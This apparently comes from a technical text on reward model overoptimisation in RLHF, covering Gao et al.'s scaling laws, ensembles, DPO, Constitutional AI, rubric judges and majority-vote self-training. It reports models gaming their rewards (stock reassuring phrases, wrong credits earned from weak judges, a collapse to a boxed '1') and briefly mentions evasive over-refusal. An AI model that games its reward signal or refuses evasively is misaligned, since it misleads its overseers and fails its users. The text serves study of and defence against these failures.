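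One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34), and with 30,000, it was a description of a pothole (proxy score 0.95, gold score 0.55). Results for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and the trend is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

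### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the average gold reward is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues fitted them separately for each method, so a β of 0.2 in one formula doesn't mean the same as a β of 0.2 in the other. (This β also has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

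The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a reward of β · exp(α/β − 1).

The KL for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, as in the first section, so we can calculate the reward for any n once we know α and β. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, not measurements.

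| Samples per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Going from 16 samples to about 1,400, where the gold reward peaks, raises the gain by 27% but takes 88 times as many samples. At 60,000 samples, the gold reward would fall back to its level at about 80.

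In the shop example from the first section, with 10,000 questions and models of 8 billion parameters, generating and scoring 16 answers per question takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, six times as much as training the student. With 1,400 answers per question, it takes 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 500 times as much as training. Most developers would therefore reach their compute limit long before overoptimisation became a problem. Even past the peak, the gain from best-of-n shrinks slowly, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. With these values, the gain would disappear completely at about 200 billion answers per question.

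Reinforcement learning is more dangerous in this respect. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that continued, a run twice as long as the best one would lose 39% of the gain, and one 2.7 times as long would lose all of it. Under the formula, these figures are the same for any values of α and β.

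The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a later experiment with 60,000 samples well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in line with d for both methods.

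### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave a higher gold reward. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size and only β changed. Small decreases in β can matter a lot because the peak depends on it exponentially. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

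More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on this task. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one only reduced the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons before they began to improve, though Gao and colleagues say that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be peculiar to the setup. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss.

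The size of the model being optimised mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

A KL penalty did not help either, except by stopping the model earlier. At any given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no better gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but the researchers could not explain why.

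"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also advises against using KL to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach the same gold reward, since a model can change in many ways that have nothing to do with the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak. A developer therefore can't apply a KL limit measured as safe for best-of-n to reinforcement learning.

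### Why noise alone cannot cause the fall

Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen in several ways, only some of which make the gold reward fall.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is then

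s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2, so half of the apparent gain is error in the proxy. A higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average, so the gold reward can rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for small, bounded errors of any distribution. Since the gold reward fell in their experiments, the errors must have been of some other kind.

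They think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking quality among unusual answers that its training data hardly covered. Suppose the shop's scorer is perfect except that it gives top marks to any answer promising a refund that the shop doesn't offer. One answer in 1,000 makes such a promise, and it is worth 0. The other answers have normally distributed quality. When the scorer picks the best of 16 samples, only 1.6% of batches contain such a promise, and the average gold reward is 1.74. With 100 samples the reward rises to 2.27. With 1,400, three batches in four contain such a promise, which the scorer picks, and the reward drops to 0.82. With enough samples, a flaw too rare to show up in an ordinary accuracy test can therefore determine most of the results.

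Gao and colleagues link regressional Goodhart to α in the fitted formulas and extremal Goodhart mostly to β. They also discuss causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length doesn't make answers informative. The fourth type is adversarial Goodhart, in which the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

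### Several reward models instead of one

If a proxy's mistakes are partly due to chance in its training, other proxies should make different ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with open models and Alpaca's instructions. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They also repeated the test with a quarter of the labels wrong, because human annotators disagree on about a quarter of comparisons.

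There are several ways to combine the five scores. With the mean, one proxy that greatly overrates a bad answer can still raise that answer's combined score. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so an answer has to score well on every proxy. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises answers on which the proxies disagree.

With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it completely. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. A KL penalty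 did little for Gao and colleagues, but it was useful here when combined with a better reward.

The extra compute depends on the size of the proxies. Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which takes 11.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for generation and training. Using five proxies instead of one adds about 3% to the total if each has 44 million parameters, and about 75% if each has 1.3 billion. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes how to avoid most of this extra compute by using one network with three separate output layers. This method reached about the same gold reward as three full reward models.

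An ensemble can catch only the errors its members don't share. If each of five proxies independently had a 10% chance of overrating the false promise of a refund, all five would do so in one case in 100,000. If the mistake came from the labels or from the pretrained model they all started from, all five would make it, and taking the lowest score wouldn't protect against it. Changing the random seed doesn't remove either source of error.

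### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method that does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, from the section on test questions, gives an answer's reward as β · ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where π is the trained model's probability for the answer and π_ref is the starting model's. DPO therefore treats the model itself as the reward model. It trains the model on pairs of answers so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred answer in each pair. The developer doesn't have to generate new answers during training, which saves compute.

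In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. For all three methods, it rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. With weak KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

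Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. These results therefore support a rise and fall that depends on d, but don't show which formula is right.

The cause differs from that in ordinary reinforcement learning, because DPO has no separate scorer to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the training data includes comparisons of only a tiny fraction of all possible answers and leaves the rest almost unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss depends only on the odds between those two. If the model started with equal odds, its loss is the same whether it gives them 50% each or 1% each, with the other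 98% on the third answer, which the data doesn't cover.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest overoptimised much less, and hardly at all with IPO. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result beside the weak effect of model size in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because, in DPO, a larger model is also a larger implied reward model, and larger reward models helped in both studies. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, although correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

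Developers using DPO get little warning of overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the quality of the model's summaries had almost no relation to how often the implied reward was higher for the preferred answer. To decide when to stop training, developers need some outside judgement of samples from the model.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

As training moves a model away from its starting point, its answers look less and less like those that the reward model learned from. An obvious remedy is to stop, collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total is

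k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

so the rounds add βd ln k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Retraining doesn't recover the part of the gain that is lost to noise, since that is in α. The estimate must also fail for very large k, because the formula doesn't hold at very short distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but a little remained after the fourth, and for most versions of the method the gains were small after the third. This agrees with the direction of the estimate, although they did not hold the total distance fixed.

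They also found that training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. This takes more compute, since over four rounds the reward model trains on ten rounds' worth of comparisons instead of four. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each round was safest, but it limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Where a model also writes the preference labels, retraining can only bring the proxy closer to that model's judgement, including any mistakes.

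### Newer models and the value of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues' models are several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt from another Qwen3 model. They asked how much the best achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe with a clear formula.

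Under a simplified model in which gold rewards are normally distributed, they prove that the gain over the starting model can't exceed

σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K limits the gain to √2 · σ · d. On Gao and colleagues' scale, where σ is 1, α for best-of-n therefore couldn't be more than about 1.41, even with a perfect scorer. The part with M means that beyond a certain KL, further optimisation can't help without more data. Doubling the comparisons raises that point by only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, KL is close to ln n − 1 when n is large, so the useful number of samples can grow only in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bound explains why the gain stops growing, but a fall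 needs a further cause such as extremal Goodhart.

In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew very slowly, in line with √(ln M), as the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds as much as going from 6,000 to about 85,000. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy, so only the results for the larger proxies favour √(ln M) over ln M. The √(ln M) curve also holds below 2,000 comparisons, where the older proxies had learned almost nothing, perhaps because the newer ones started from better pretrained models.

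Aouad and colleagues gave higher weight to the better-scoring answers in a fixed sample, which imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They trained no model by reinforcement learning and did not refit the original α and β. They leave tests with human preferences and real training to future work. The newer evidence therefore supports the view that the reward model's data sets a limit, but it doesn't show whether the formula for reinforcement learning holds for current models.

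### Choosing less greedily

A developer can also reduce overoptimisation with soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 10 and two answers scored 0.9 and 0.8, the first is chosen 73% of the time. The highest-scored answer is therefore chosen less often than in ordinary best-of-n, whether or not it is actually the best.

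In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduced HedgeTune, which uses a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores to find the best n or λ. In one test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also proposed drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which has only one setting to tune and comes very close to the ideal KL-penalised result.

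HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as n grows, the average gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer has a gold reward of 1 if its proxy score is in the top 1% but outside the top 0.01%, or if it is in the top 0.0001%, and 0 otherwise. The average reward then rises to about 0.9 at n = 1,000, falls to about 0.1 at 100,000 and rises again to almost 1 at 10 million. The theorem holds if quality changes direction only once as the proxy score rises, which may be common in practice.

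The larger difficulty is that tuning needs gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a stronger model that would take too much compute to run on every answer. This scoring takes little compute compared with sampling. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, so finding out that 100 samples are enough would free compute for a lot of careful scoring. However, the chosen setting is only as good as the stronger model's judgement, and the developer would need to tune it again after changing the generator or the proxy.

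*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that instead corrects each score. A small predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When its predictions for a new answer are poor, that answer is probably unlike the ones it learned from, and the method lowers the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy with the corrected score kept improving. The method directly targets extremal Goodhart, but it can also penalise an answer that is unusual because it is very good.

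Less greedy selection has not worked as well outside text generation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control robots, where a verifier scores candidate actions for both safety and progress on the task. With 75 candidates, soft best-of-n gave only a modest improvement. The value of λ that led to the most tasks being completed safely did not always give the fewest safety violations, and the best value depended on the type of error in the verifier.

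## Constitutional AI: when a model writes the preference labels

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a model to study overoptimisation, and Anthropic did something similar to train an assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model decide which answers were less harmful, using a short list of written principles they called a constitution. Lambert calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper also named the wider method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

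### Revising answers, then comparing them

The method started from an assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, the researchers gave this model prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then had it criticise each answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and rewrite it. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. Its rewritten answer called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

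The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful answers, leaving out the critiques. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, rewriting without a critique worked almost as well.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then received a multiple-choice question containing the prompt, both answers and one principle from a second list of 16. The label was the feedback model's probability for each answer, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning.

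The pipeline combined human and synthetic data. People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. A model generated the other harmful prompts from examples, much as Gopher had generated test questions. People wrote all 135,296 helpfulness prompts and supplied the same number of helpfulness comparisons. The reward model was trained on these human comparisons and on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons that the feedback model labelled.

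### The comparison with human labels

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the test favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The human labels predated this instruction and had probably rewarded evasiveness.

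The assistant trained on human labels often gave replies such as "I can't answer that", and Bai and colleagues suspect that it became more evasive as training continued. Such a refusal fits almost any harmful prompt, so human labels can also lead a model to rely on a stock reply. A developer who changes the written principles can have the model relabel the data, without paying human annotators again as a change to their instructions would require.

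### How over-training produced stock phrases

Bai and colleagues report that too much reinforcement learning could make the new assistant too harsh towards users, or lead it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. One model correctly rejected a question about white superiority, then told the person asking, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The paper gives examples but doesn't count how often the problem occurred.

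A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the error cancels out when two answers are compared. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly points out that a fixed bias can't make the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rises. Bias does harm when it varies between answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the gold reward plus a bias that depends on the answer, plus noise. In these terms, reward hacking is training that increases the bias instead of the gold reward.

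A reassuring phrase can contribute to that bias on almost every prompt. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the feedback model gives a 60% probability to the one that ends with the phrase. A reward model trained on comparisons normally sets the difference between two scores to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability in the label, so the phrase adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to an answer's score. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.41/β). If 2% of answers contained the phrase before this training, 54% of the optimal model's answers would contain it at β = 0.1, and 98.5% at β = 0.05.

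The model is also likely to learn the phrase before it learns more useful changes. Adding the number of a domestic abuse helpline improves answers to a few prompts, but the phrase raises the score on nearly every prompt, so training reinforces it much more often. The reward model scores each answer separately, so repeating the phrase across answers doesn't reduce its reward.

Overoptimisation and mode collapse therefore occur together. The phrase still raises the proxy reward even when it adds nothing or sounds patronising, and answers to very different questions become more alike.

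### The countermeasures

Bai and colleagues describe three countermeasures, which required almost no extra compute. They judged the effects on the assistant's answers only qualitatively.

The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. Three of the 16 published principles for comparing answers do this, for example by warning against answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Since the researchers chose a principle at random for each comparison, this wording affected about a fifth of the labels. It targets harshness more directly than repetition across prompts, which a model can't detect by comparing two answers to the same prompt.

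Bai and colleagues also used 16 principles instead of one, and report that this made the reward model more robust. In the first stage, the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied but did not measure this. The gain in robustness probably has the same limit as the reward model ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, because one feedback model applied all the principles. If that model had a general preference for warm endings, it could affect every label.

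The third countermeasure was to soften the labels by keeping the feedback model's probabilities. Hard labels record only which answer won, so if the model always gives 60% to the answer with the stock phrase, that answer is labelled the winner every time. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. The table shows how strongly one label can favour an answer under each limit, using the same formulas and β = 0.1.

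| Limit on the label | Highest label | Score difference | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99%, for example | 4.6 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20–80% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 million |
| 40–60% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |

For a label of 99%, the strictest limit has the same effect as making the KL penalty 11 times stronger. The stock phrase still gains a factor of 58, so softer labels reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The limit also removes information, because a slightly better answer and a much safer one can both get a label of 60%.

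### Model calls and prices

Human labelling also requires two answers to compare, so Constitutional AI adds only one model call per comparison, to produce the label. Most of its model calls came from the first stage.

| Step | Calls per prompt | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, four critiques and four rewrites | 9 | 1.65 million |
| Helpful answers for fine-tuning | 2 | 0.27 million |
| Two answers and one label | 3 | 0.55 million |

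Leaving out the critiques would have saved about 730,000 calls. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't require a separate call, but the feedback model has to write an explanation instead of only assigning probabilities to two options.

Judging a comparison carefully may take two model calls, because the order of the answers can affect the judge's choice. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that when they swapped the answers, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position again in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They therefore labelled each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

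"RLAIF vs. RLHF: Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback" estimates the price of labelling summaries of Reddit posts with GPT-4, at 2023 prices. Each call used 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens of reasoning.

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 ≈ $0.06

Human annotation cost about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for the 304 words in an average comparison. At these rates, the 182,831 harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI would cost about $11,000 from a model and $122,000 from people. With Lambert's estimates for 2026 from the first section, the model's labels would cost less than $2,000 and the human labels at least $180,000. These comparisons are rough because conversations can be much longer than summaries and the estimates leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model.

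Using more compute per label doesn't always improve the labels. Lee and colleagues had the judge write 16 explanations for each order of the answers and averaged the results. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how randomly they sampled the explanations.

### Where AI labels matched human ones

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with a model's estimate of it. Two questions in the review are how closely the estimate matches human preferences and how the model's bias affects training. To test the final result, Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models on labels from either people or the largest PaLM 2, then had human raters judge the models' answers.

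| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those from SFT alone | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those from SFT alone | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (SFT alone: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

AI and human labels showed no significant difference for summaries and helpful replies, and AI labels did better on harmlessness, even though reward models trained on AI labels agreed less often with human preferences. For summaries, they agreed 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for reward models trained on human labels.

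The experiment was not designed to show the effects of too much training. Lee and colleagues chose which version of each model to test partly by using a model judge and reading a dozen examples. Before people rated the summaries, they also removed meaningless symbols from the ends, which they suspected were caused by reward hacking.

Stock phrases appeared here as well. Several summaries from the model trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?", although the original posts did not ask this. Someone who sees this ending once may find it only slightly odd. Human raters, like reward models, can miss repetition because they judge each answer separately.

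Lee and colleagues also used the judge's score, from 1 to 10, directly as the reward, without training a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from SFT alone 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small judge supplied labels for a reward model. One likely advantage is that a general judge doesn't need retraining as the model's answers change, but the judge must run on every answer during training.

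### Rubrics written for each prompt

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used model judges with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five, and another requires each to come from a different culture and period. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can't check. A later section covers a different approach, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own other answers.

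A rubric reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. A shop's rubric for questions about returns might give 5 points for stating the deadline, 3 for saying who pays the postage and 2 for being polite. A polite answer that states the deadline but not who pays the postage scores 0.7, while a stock apology scores at most 0.2. Specific criteria therefore limit the score of a generic answer, as long as the judge applies them correctly.

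Scoring answers against rubrics can take much more compute than Constitutional AI, where the feedback model labelled each comparison once. A rubric must first be written for each prompt, usually by a model, and the judge model must then score every answer. If a developer trains for five epochs on 12,500 prompts and samples eight answers each time, the judge must score 500,000 answers. This gives developers a reason to use a small judge.

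### Training against a weak or a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much quality is lost by using a weaker judge. At the data company Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did two training runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge that is much more expensive to run.

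The researchers checked the judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

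| Judge and subject | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts. The share of wrong credits can rise even if the model isn't getting better at exploiting the judge. As the model runs out of real improvements, wrong credits make up more of the new credits, even if the judge makes mistakes at a constant rate.

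A separate medical test, HealthBench, provides stronger evidence of harm. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The better judge therefore prevented a decline over this length of training, although it still made mistakes.

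The strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weak one, but the two made similar kinds of mistakes. Both gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, for content an answer never stated, or just for being on the right topic. Combining two such judges might therefore help less than their different origins suggest.

A developer with a weak judge can also stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that doesn't need a better judge. They add the rubric to the prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until or nearly until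 the end. Each check requires generating 3,000 answers but no calls to the panel.

A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges given the rubrics preferred it to the original, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so an extra claim could gain points but never lose any. Some other rubrics subtract points for common mistakes, and one rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reproduces asks for such criteria, with weights of −1 or −2.

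## Self-training on majority answers: when agreement is the reward

In self-training, the model being trained also supplies the reward, whereas the judges in the rubric experiments were separate models that didn't change during training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated the most frequent final answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewarded every answer that matched it. This method, self-rewarded training (SRT), needs problems but no solutions. It takes no more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning, which already samples several answers per problem.

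Majority voting works well when a model's mistakes are scattered. If the model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will almost always be the most common among 32 samples. Voting can do harm when the mistakes coincide. Suppose every error is the same wrong answer and the model answers 16 times. The majority is then correct in about 79% of cases for a model that is right 60% of the time, but in only 21% for a model that is right 40% of the time.

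Like inverse probability scaling, the method needs answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't suit the shop's chatbot.

### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, AMC. SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's with each training set. When trained on MATH or AIME problems, the model did about as well with SRT as with reinforcement learning on the true answers. When trained on DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance of reinforcement learning on the true answers.

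Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the true answers kept improving accuracy. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came about halfway through the first pass, and repeated problems can't explain the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The evidence on MATH is less clear, because the paper's main text reports a collapse after more than two passes, but its appendix describes gains similar to those from true answers.

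After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every problem with a few unrelated tokens and a boxed 1. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1. These responses earned full reward because all 32 answers to each problem agreed.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a maximum of 2 (one point for agreement and one for a valid format), while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer was 1 in about 2.4% of the problems, so the model did no better than if it had answered 1 every time. In another response from a model trained by majority vote, the reasoning correctly reached −5/3, but the final answer was 1.

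Variety can fall while accuracy is still rising. Ye and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on test problems without their answers. On AMC, training on majority answers raised average accuracy from 17.5% to 21.1%, but the share of problems solved by at least one of eight answers fell from 49.4% to 31.3%.

### The learning signal in a group of 16 answers

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Shafayat and colleagues used a related algorithm without the division, which changes the sizes of the advantages below but not their signs.

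Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42, and 10 of 16 samples give it. Those 10 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The correct samples have an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = 0.77 and the others have −1.29. An answer key would produce the same advantages.

If 10 samples instead give 36 and only four give 42, the vote rewards the wrong answer.

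| Answers in the group | Advantage of 42, majority vote | Advantage of 42, answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 give 42, 6 give others | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| 10 give 36, 4 give 42, 2 give others | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 15 give 36, 1 gives 42 | −3.87 | +3.87 |

A single correct answer among 15 identical wrong ones is therefore penalised most strongly. If all 16 samples give the same answer, whether 36 or 42, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An answer key wouldn't help if that shared answer were wrong, because every reward would then be 0.

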